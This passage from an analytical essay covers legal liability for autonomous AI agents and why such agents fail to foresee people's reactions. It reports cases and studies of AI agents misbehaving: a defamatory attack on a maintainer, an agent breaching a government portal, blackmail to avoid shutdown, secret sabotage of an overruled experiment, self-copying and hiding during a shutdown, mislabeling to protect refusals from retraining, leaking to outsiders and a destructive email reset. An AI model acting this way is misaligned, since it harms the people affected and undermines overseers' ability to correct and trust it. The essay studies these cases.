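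Shambaugh would also need to identify the operator. An American plaintiff can sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to order a company such as GitHub to hand over account records. To protect anonymous speech, many courts first require evidence that the claim has merit. Shambaugh's claim is weak on falsity, so the case could end before he learned whom he was suing. Even if he got the records, they might lead only to an email address that the operator had created for the agent.

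Shambaugh doesn't seem eager to find out who operated the agent. On The Shamblog he wrote that he had clues to the operator's location and demographic but wouldn't share them, because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. He did ask GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record. If he changes his mind and wants to sue, he would normally have until 11 February 2027 in the many US states that allow only one year for defamation claims.

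Because the operator used several model providers, Shambaugh would have to get records from each company to learn which model wrote the post, and the companies may have already deleted them. Without those records, each company could say that a competitor's model was responsible. A provider might also invoke Section 230, though that would be a weak defense if its own model wrote the post.

Supporters of company liability often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision in which a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. MacCarthy's *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* cites the case as a reason to treat chatbots as agents of the companies that provide them. But Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website to talk to its customers. In the Matplotlib case, the closest match to Air Canada is the operator,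 who gave the agent a website and told it to write.

HIIG distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful statements. The second might suit agents better, since a human may not have chosen the words. HIIG looks to the EU's AI Act for such a duty but wrongly classifies OpenClaw agents as general-purpose AI models. OpenClaw runs other companies' models, so the Act's duty to assess a model's systemic risks would fall mainly on those companies and would do little about reckless instructions in an agent's SOUL.md file.

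### AB 316 and the "autonomous" defence

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". Legislators passed the provision as Assembly Bill 316, for which LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. The law firm Baker Botts says it took effect on 1 January 2026. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis lists the state's federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

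The statute removes a defence but doesn't create a new kind of claim, so a plaintiff still has to prove defamation, negligence or some other wrong. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

If Shambaugh sued the operator under California law, the operator couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent had acted alone, but could argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to attack a maintainer. That would have been a respectable argument in February 2026, when there was hardly any precedent. It gets weaker with each published case, because anyone now setting up a similar agent has had plenty of warning.

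AB 316 also makes the long argument over who wrote the Matplotlib post less important. Shambaugh could sue the operator for ordering the attack or, if there was no order, for letting the agent publish unsupervised. Proof of an order would still make fault much easier to show.

### Platform terms, spam law and collected addresses

GitHub's terms of service have long allowed "machine accounts" on condition that a human sets up the account, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what it does. Rathbun's operator was therefore answerable to GitHub from the start. Because the terms are a contract between GitHub and the account's owner, GitHub can suspend the account for a breach, but Shambaugh gets no compensation under them.

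The main American law on unwanted email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, covers both single and bulk emails whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. Senders must identify the message as an advertisement, include a postal address, and offer a way to opt out. The AI Village thank-you notes sold nothing, so these rules almost certainly didn't apply to them. Australia's Spam Act is stricter, requiring consent in advance, but it also covers only commercial messages. The email to Rob Pike probably broke neither law, even if he was in Sydney when he received it.

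An iLands agent that offers research for $20 is advertising a service. If its emails to Americans lacked an opt-out notice or a postal address, they probably broke CAN-SPAM. It is less clear who is responsible, because the Act covers both people who send a message and people who induce others to send one for them. Either the user who created the agent or the company that gave it an email account and a shrinking budget could be responsible. Only regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce the Act, so recipients such as Ernie Smith can't sue under it.

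Whether a message sells anything matters less under European data-protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an email address that identifies a person is personal data even if anyone can find it online. Whoever decides to collect and use it needs a lawful basis, which for an unrequested email would usually be a "legitimate interest" that the recipient's interests don't outweigh. They must also tell the person where they got the address, no later than in their first message.

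Claude Opus 4.5's method of finding hidden addresses in code changes would be hard to defend under that test, because some of the programmers had chosen not to display them. The GDPR would apply to an operator based in the EU, but it may not apply to Sage, an American nonprofit. It covers organisations outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, and it is doubtful that sending a thank-you note counts as either.

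### The lawsuits so far

Most defamation suits over AI concern chatbots. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) surveys disputes including those of Brian Hood, Jeffery Battle and Mark Walters. All three objected to answers that a chatbot or AI-assisted search engine gave to people's questions, rather than to anything a system published about them unprompted.

Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after a ChatGPT answer to a journalist described him as accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Lambert notes in *Defamation in the AI Age* that Walters wasn't a party to the lawsuit ChatGPT was describing. He lost, as California Insider's *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation* reports. The Georgia court gave several reasons in 2025, including that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had shown neither fault nor damage.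 The first reason would help Rathbun's operator much less, because the Matplotlib post was public and persuaded some readers, while ChatGPT's answer went to one journalist, who checked it.

The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google was still pending in September 2026. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes its "sensational" theory of actual malice, in which a chatbot allegedly "rats out" its maker. Like an agent's apology, the chatbot's account is weak evidence, and a court would need better evidence of what people at Google knew. This case also concerns chatbot output rather than an autonomous agent.

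In *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*, Satterfield (2026) presents a University of Tennessee coach's defamation suit as a test of AI-generated content. She wrote in November, and it is unclear how far the suit has progressed or whether an agent was involved. Someone who asks a chatbot for a false story and then posts it has published it themselves, so the suit shouldn't count as a case about an agent acting on its own unless there is evidence that software published the material.

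#### Amazon v. Perplexity

The case closest to agents involves Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can buy things on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon tried to block the assistant, demanded that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order.

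WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. They also rejected the idea that the assistant itself could access them, calling it "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

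In a narrow decision, the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including torts (civil wrongs such as defamation and negligence), and whether Amazon could restrict its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who hosts McCarthy's post on his blog, asked what this means for the users, since a company that can't sue Perplexity might sue them instead.

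Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling in Perplexity's favor. It argues that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes a trade association warning of "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for what its agent does. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had supported the narrower reading of the hacking laws. On 10 September, the court refused to rehear the case, according to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026). The case is now back in the district court, and Amazon has amended its complaint.

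Comet's assistant is an agent, but it doesn't choose its own targets. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". A user who asks for batteries expects the assistant to go shopping, whereas Rathbun's operator says they never asked for an attack on anyone. By analogy, the court's reasoning would still suggest that the operator is responsible, because OpenClaw, like Comet, runs on the user's own machine. A company that ran its users' agents on its own servers would have a harder time using Perplexity's argument.

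### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

In the Medicare case, an agent went well beyond its task. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

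Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament show how long the news took to reach Albanese's office. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Period | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI's security team documented the breach by the end of this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had a record of the breach but hadn't told Services Australia |
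| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office didn't know |

OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which partly excuses the first delay. The second delay is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI only had to send an email. It eventually sent one to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff then took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, so the government was slow too, though its nine days are about a tenth of the total.

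Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations in late September. He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

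The government set up a taskforce, and its agencies carried out a rapid review. It also plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, and Information Age thinks the breach has strengthened the case for it. None of these measures penalises OpenAI. Prosecutors would probably struggle with an ordinary hacking charge, because such offences usually require intent and the agent was assigned to research medical spending. A legal deadline for reporting breaches would be easier to enforce, and it could have prevented most of the 29-day delay.

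### Should developers be liable as well as operators?

In the Medicare case, OpenAI both built the model and ran the agent, so there was no separate operator to hold responsible. When the roles are separate, the argument for holding only the operator liable is mostly that the operator has control over the task, the accounts and whether anyone checks the output. A model provider sees millions of conversations and often can't tell a legitimate complaint from a smear. OpenClaw's developers see even less because the software runs on other people's machines. If they had to pay for every misuse, they might stop giving it away. The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* notes that new liability rules or costly judgments could threaten AI companies' business, and quotes the view that there is "a good argument to be made on either side".

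Holding the big AI companies liable would also do little about open models on personal computers, since anyone can run a downloaded model without its maker knowing. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Shambaugh points out that self-regulation by those companies won't help with such models either.

But operators are often hard to find. Suppose an attack does $10,000 of damage and victims manage to identify one operator in ten. Operators then pay an average of $1,000 per attack. If reviewing posts to prevent each attack would cost an operator $2,000 in time, a purely selfish operator wouldn't do it, even though the review would prevent $10,000 of damage. A model provider is much easier to find and can improve the behaviour of every agent that uses its model.

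The operator may also be unable to fix the fault. In UK AISI's replays, telling Mythos 5 that its targets were real people made no measurable difference to how often it attacked. Carefully explaining the facts would therefore have given an operator little protection, and only Anthropic could retrain the model. Nenad N, a commenter on The Shamblog, similarly criticised Rathbun's set-up, writing that the "entire safety layer" was in SOUL.md. That overlooks the model's own safety training but is a reasonable complaint about software that lets an agent publish without approval.

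Operators should bear most of the liability when they let an agent contact or write about strangers unsupervised, because they can prevent the harm with a few minutes' reading. Developers should share it when they knew about a specific fault and released or kept selling the product without fixing it, which is close to Volokh's idea of liability after notice. AB 316 is compatible with this approach because it denies the autonomy defence to both developers and operators and lets each present evidence of the other's fault.

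Neither rule helps a victim much if they can't find the operator or tell which model was involved. Shambaugh, writing on The Shamblog, has called for rules on identifying AI agents and tracing their owners, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. Platforms could make operators traceable without exposing them all publicly by verifying who is behind each agent's account and releasing the name only under a court order.

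## Why the agents did not foresee the reactions

Under AB 316, an operator can still argue that the agent's actions were unforeseeable. The agents also failed to foresee how people would react. MJ Rathbun's plan after the attack on Shambaugh had no step for a public backlash, and Claude Opus 4.5 spent four sessions on the email to Rob Pike without mentioning how he might react.

The model may be unable to predict the reaction, even when someone asks it to. It may be able to predict the reaction if asked, but not use that ability while working on a task. Or it may predict the reaction and go ahead anyway, perhaps because provoking the reaction is its goal.

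A researcher could tell these apart by stopping an agent just before it acts, asking it how the person will respond, and then letting it continue with its answer in its context.

| Explanation | Answer when asked | Behaviour with the answer in view |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Wrong | Little change, because the answer is wrong |
| Neglect | Right | Stops or changes the plan |
| Acceptance | Right | Goes ahead |

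The test isn't perfect, because a reminder also hints that the researcher wants the agent to stop.

"Predict" here refers only to what a model writes when asked. Jeff, a reader of The Shamblog, doubts that agents do anything more, and thinks Rathbun was just "responding the way it sees other responses on the internet". He may be right, but Rathbun's behavior would still count as neglect if the same model could describe the likely backlash when asked.

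An operator can leave an agent ignorant of how people will react by not giving it a project's rules. An operator can also encourage the agent to neglect those reactions by setting a goal based on the number of actions it takes, or to accept them by including the line "Don't stand down" in its personality file.

### How well models predict people

Models often predict the direction of a reaction correctly but misjudge its size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had models play the participants in foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had already run on people. In three experiments, the simulated participants responded in the same direction as the humans, but the strength of the effect could differ.

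How strongly people will react matters a great deal for an agent about to email strangers. An agent could correctly predict that some recipients would be irritated and still not foresee that a famous programmer would denounce it to a huge audience. Binksmith, who is human, also underestimated how negative people would be.

General models also predict individual behaviour less accurately than they could. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a language model called Chiron specifically to predict people. It predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general models, a relative gain that would raise 50% accuracy to about 64%. It also cut the error in estimating the size of experimental effects by 82% to 94%.

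Even good forecasts of how each recipient will react can mislead an agent that sends many emails. Each recipient may be unlikely to object, but somebody in a large group probably will. To foresee that objection, the agent would have to consider how the angriest recipient will react.

#### How models see an accuser

Rathbun's attack depended on how onlookers would judge someone who makes a public accusation. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compared models with people on a similar question. In the main scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The doctor can keep quiet, report it inside the clinic, tell the authorities or go to the press.

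Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated the doctor who reported more favorably than people did. On a six-point scale, their ratings were 0.59 to 1.59 points higher for his concern for others and 0.08 to 1.71 points lower for his wish to harm the colleague. When people explained a similar case in their own words, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. At most 1% of answers from Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, mentioned such a wish.

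Wu and Shi then checked whether Gemma's internal activity showed a suspicion of malice that its ratings did not. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that identifies a motive from a model's internal activity, and found about as little suspicion of malice there as in the ratings. Gemma therefore seems to have failed to infer malice, rather than inferring it and disregarding it.

The result is of limited help in explaining Rathbun. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the accuser a grudge, Gemma named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. Rathbun had an obvious grudge because Shambaugh had just closed its pull request, so a model asked about a person in that position would probably have suspected spite. The study also concerns humans who report real misconduct, who are more sympathetic than software complaining about a rule for beginners' issues.

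### Knowing what people think and using it

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want "theory of mind". A model can have one form of this ability and lack another. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier.

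The researchers asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A later version of the study includes newer models:

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
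| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that Mary couldn't know about the mould, then often judged her as if she did.

Instructing GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score for predicting actions to only 62.8%. In one story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would call animal control because of the snake, which the neighbour couldn't see.

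Reminding a model of its own answer about what the person knew worked much better, at least for some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgments, so it had failed mostly because it didn't use that answer. GPT-4o still scored only 42.2% on judgments after the reminder, which suggests that it also lacked some of the ability.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar mixture in three small open models. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a reminder raised the score on actions from 28.9% to 63.2%. Worked examples raised that score about as much but lowered the model's score on judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that part of the gap is recoverable and leave open whether the rest is due to missing ability.

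These results may not describe the best models of late 2026, since GPT-5 is more than a year old and the three open models were never close to the frontier. But a model that expects the neighbour to know about the snake makes the same mistake as an agent that assumes the recipient of its email can see its good intentions. In the AI Village case, Opus meant to be kind and had read about Pike's career, but Pike saw only an unsolicited email from a machine.

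### Agents that recognise a harm and cause it anyway

Answering questions about a story is easier than remembering the answer in the middle of a long task. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, using pairs of nearly identical tasks in which only one would cause harm. When the researchers showed the agents the relevant pages and asked whether to stop, agents that could reason before answering could usually tell the tasks apart. They answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of the harmless ones.

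When the same agents carried out the tasks, they caused 18% to 51% of the harms. They had answered "stop" for 81% to 89% of the harms they caused.

The agents failed to foresee the reactions partly because they had read the relevant information much earlier. An agent answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the important fact about a person was on the page in front of it, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. An agent that reads a project's policy, then spends an hour on code and build errors, is in a similar position.

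This is the best evidence for neglect, but it doesn't rule out acceptance. *SEAM* reports that agents often mentioned the harm in their written reasoning during the task and still confirmed the action, so those agents had consulted what they knew.

In ordinary chat, too, some models recognise risks but don't reply safely. *GrandGuard* (2026) tested conversations with older adults and compared the share of prompts each model recognised as risky with the share of its replies that were safe. For some models, the first share was up to 50 percentage points higher. The Claude Sonnet models had no such gap, because they replied safely more often than they flagged a risk. GPT-4.1 Mini had none either, but only because it recognised few of the risks.

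Stronger models may also act more consistently with what they believe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from their probability estimates and used those beliefs to predict the models' decisions. For highly capable models, these predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in decisions, while weaker models' choices were much noisier. The models answered separate questions rather than carrying out long tasks with tools, so the finding is encouraging for an agent's single decisions but is weak evidence about how it behaves late in a long task.

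#### A consequence that models did consider

In one experiment by Lynch and colleagues, a prediction about consequences strongly affected what models did. The researchers asked models to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds in all 18 transcripts, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts when the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" examples to train such refusals out of future models. The error rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt said they would use "compliant" examples for this instead. Other Claude models showed the same pattern. The correct label never changed, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference in error rates.

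In the UK replays, by contrast, facts about who would be hurt had no measurable effect on Mythos 5. The two tests are too different for a firm comparison, but they suggest that how a model uses a prediction depends on what the prediction is about. The Claude models changed their answers to protect refusals they approved of, while in the replays, acting on the facts would have kept Mythos 5 from finishing its task.

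### Blackmail and the prediction of fear

A general inability to predict people can't explain every failure. In Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" experiments, published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Blackmail works only if the victim is afraid, so these models could at least produce a plan that depended on a person's reaction.

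But the models may not have calculated very much. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude 4 read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models also misbehaved less after the researchers trained them on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of such stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

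The same group compared several kinds of training by averaging results from three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Without extra training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation lowered this only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%.

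A much smaller set of conversations did equally well. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice but took no action.

That result is evidence of neglect, because if learning to give better advice improves a model's own conduct, the model probably had some usable knowledge that it wasn't applying when it acted. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat without tools. Adding tools to the training exercises reduced misbehaviour, even though the users' requests didn't require the tools. An agent with an email account could well have learned from chat how to discuss a rude letter without learning to avoid sending one.

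The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have stopped blackmailing in Anthropic's tests. Good scores for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence of good behaviour, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

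#### When the reaction is part of the plan

The clearest examples of acceptance come from simulations in which Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional AI laboratory where the project lead had overruled their objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team "would likely simply restart it". It therefore secretly replaced some data so that the experiment would run but do nothing.

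Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. The other eleven models interfered secretly in only one of their 220 runs, though most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team.

In another version, the project lead discovered the sabotage. Gemini decided to confess because it expected and wanted an uproar, hoping to stall the experiment by "starting a massive investigation".

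The researchers also wrote a scenario based on the Rathbun case, but with a shutdown instead of a rejected contribution. The operator asked the agent, Gemini, to close its pull requests and write a final post. Gemini copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make more copies. When the operator objected, Gemini removed the public request but made a secret copy, so it had understood the operator well enough to hide what it was doing.

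The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted some scenarios until they found them. In 12 of the 20 laboratory runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. These simulations show that acceptance happens, but not that it's common.

### What makes agents report people to outsiders

The effect of an operator's instructions is easiest to see in experiments where agents report wrongdoing. Developer Theo Browne's SnitchBench test gives a model incriminating company documents and an email tool. One version includes the instruction to "act boldly in service of your values". *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) reports that models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs of that version and the media in 18.9%.

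Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two other models contacted the government every time, while o4-mini did so just over a quarter of the time. When Willison ran a similar test with documents about a fraudulent drug trial, o4-mini wrote only to the company's compliance and legal staff, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote to a regulator, ProPublica and the Wall Street Journal. Willison called the exercise "play-acting" and attributed the result to the instruction about acting boldly.

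Anthropic tested that idea with Petri, a tool in which one AI stages a scenario for another. Anthropic placed models in fictional organisations, gave them routine work and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. It then removed one feature of the scenario at a time.

Removing the prompt's encouragement to act independently had the largest or nearly the largest effect on every model. GPT-5's average whistleblowing score fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05. Scores also fell, though by less, when the company's leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing or when the "wrongdoing" was harmless.

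Models still sometimes tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that they were following the pattern of a whistleblower story. An agent that thinks about the official who will open the email should realise that a tip about sugar in candy would waste that person's time.

In a 2026 scenario by Lynch and colleagues, models leaked much less often. The agent worked at a fictional Anthropic or another AI company, found evidence that a public safety claim was false, and failed to get its managers to correct it. Its instructions included doing the right thing "even when it's hard". Across 13 models, the agent sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs, or 3.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 did so most often, in 3 of 20 runs.

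That doesn't prove that models have improved since SnitchBench, because the story, the instructions and the scoring all differed. The strict count also leaves out agents that persuade a human to leak information. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 found that it couldn't contact outsiders and turned to Jenny, a junior researcher whom it described in its reasoning as "scared but possibly willing to act". It gave her evidence, told her who was relying on the false claim, and helped her write a question that wouldn't look like whistleblowing. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career.

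A model that can do this understands a good deal about a frightened person, so the same model could probably have guessed, a few months earlier in AI Village, that some programmers dislike unsolicited email.

### Agents with email and real people

Shapira and colleagues ran the agents in *Agents of Chaos* with real people rather than the invented ones in those simulations, although these people were trying to cause trouble. The best-known case began when Natalie Shapira told an agent called Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep it secret. Ash belonged to her colleague Chris Wendler and ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

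Ash revealed that a secret existed, so Shapira asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages. After she kept pressing, it offered to reset the email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. Ash asked for approval twice, and Shapira gave it both times. Ash then wiped its email set-up.

The reset left Wendler without a working email system, and the secret message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. "You broke my toy," he wrote. The next day, Ash posted on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work". Another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password.

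Shapira and colleagues attribute the reset to a lack of common sense, because the agent, Ash, didn't realise that its owner would lose the use of the account too. But Ash had chosen the word "nuclear" and had asked for confirmation twice, which suggests that it recognised the step as drastic. It asked only the person who wanted the email gone, whose approval was easy to predict and gave no indication of how the account's owner would react.

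Other agents applied what they knew about privacy only when a request looked suspicious. One refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but when asked for the full email, it sent it with the number, bank details and medical information included. Doug, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, grew suspicious of a stranger who wanted a meeting with its owner and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address while doing so.

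The researchers place their agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out a task by itself, while one at level 3 can also recognize when a task is beyond its ability and hand it over to a human. Ash fits level 2 well. It would have avoided the reset if it had understood Wendler better or had been in the habit of asking him.

### The error in each case

The experiments show that all three explanations are possible, and the explanation is not the same in every case. The table gives the mistake in each case and the explanation that fits it best.

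| Case | Mistake | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village, thank-you emails | Took sending a message for an act of kindness | Neglect |
| AI Village, autumn emails | Read a polite refusal as approval | Neglect, since one agent had understood the refusal |
| Matplotlib, the closed pull request | Read a policy as prejudice | Unclear, with the personality file a likely influence |
| Matplotlib, the attack | Expected a public accusation to win acceptance | Neglect or acceptance |
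| iLands | Treated the lack of a known ban as permission | Partly ignorance, since no agent saw the others' emails |
| TomWikiAssist | Expected uninvolved editors to take its side | Unclear |
| UK AISI test | Made no plan for people becoming suspicious | Acceptance of the harm, neglect of the suspicion |

An agent's use of the word "appreciated" in AI Village shows how the first mistake could happen. Binksmith had asked for confirmation that each recipient appreciated the act. In AI Digest's account of the first day, an agent announces "All 9 Teammates Now Appreciated!", using the word for its own appreciation of the recipients. The teammates were apparently the other nine agents, although Binksmith had asked for kindness to humans.

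By the second day, the agents had received a few replies and were met otherwise with silence, which they "interpreted optimistically", according to the same account. Silence is weak evidence of approval at best, because a recipient who liked the email may send nothing, as may someone who deleted it unread.

The agents explained consent well within an hour of Binksmith's ban, which is some evidence that they had the relevant knowledge all along. But the ban had already made the problem clear to them, much as a reminder does in SimpleToM, so their explanation doesn't show what they would have answered on 22 December if someone had asked how strangers would feel.

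In the Matplotlib case, Rathbun allowed for resistance from Shambaugh and published anyway, which suggests it accepted that risk. But it didn't plan for a wider backlash, which suggests neglect or ignorance. Its forecast was partly right, since the post did persuade some readers. The misjudgment may also have been partly the operator's.

Nobody can ask the model that wrote the attack how its target would react, because the operator used several models and hasn't said which one wrote it. Sage could still run this test for the Pike email. It knows the model and should have the full prompts, although it left them out of the public data. It could restart Opus 4.5 from 18:39 on Christmas Day, when the address and subject line were filled in but the message was blank, and ask how Pike would react. Opus 4.5 was already in use a month before the email, so it couldn't have learned the outcome in training.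 In half of the runs, Sage could leave the answer in the agent's context, then count how often the agent still clicked Send.
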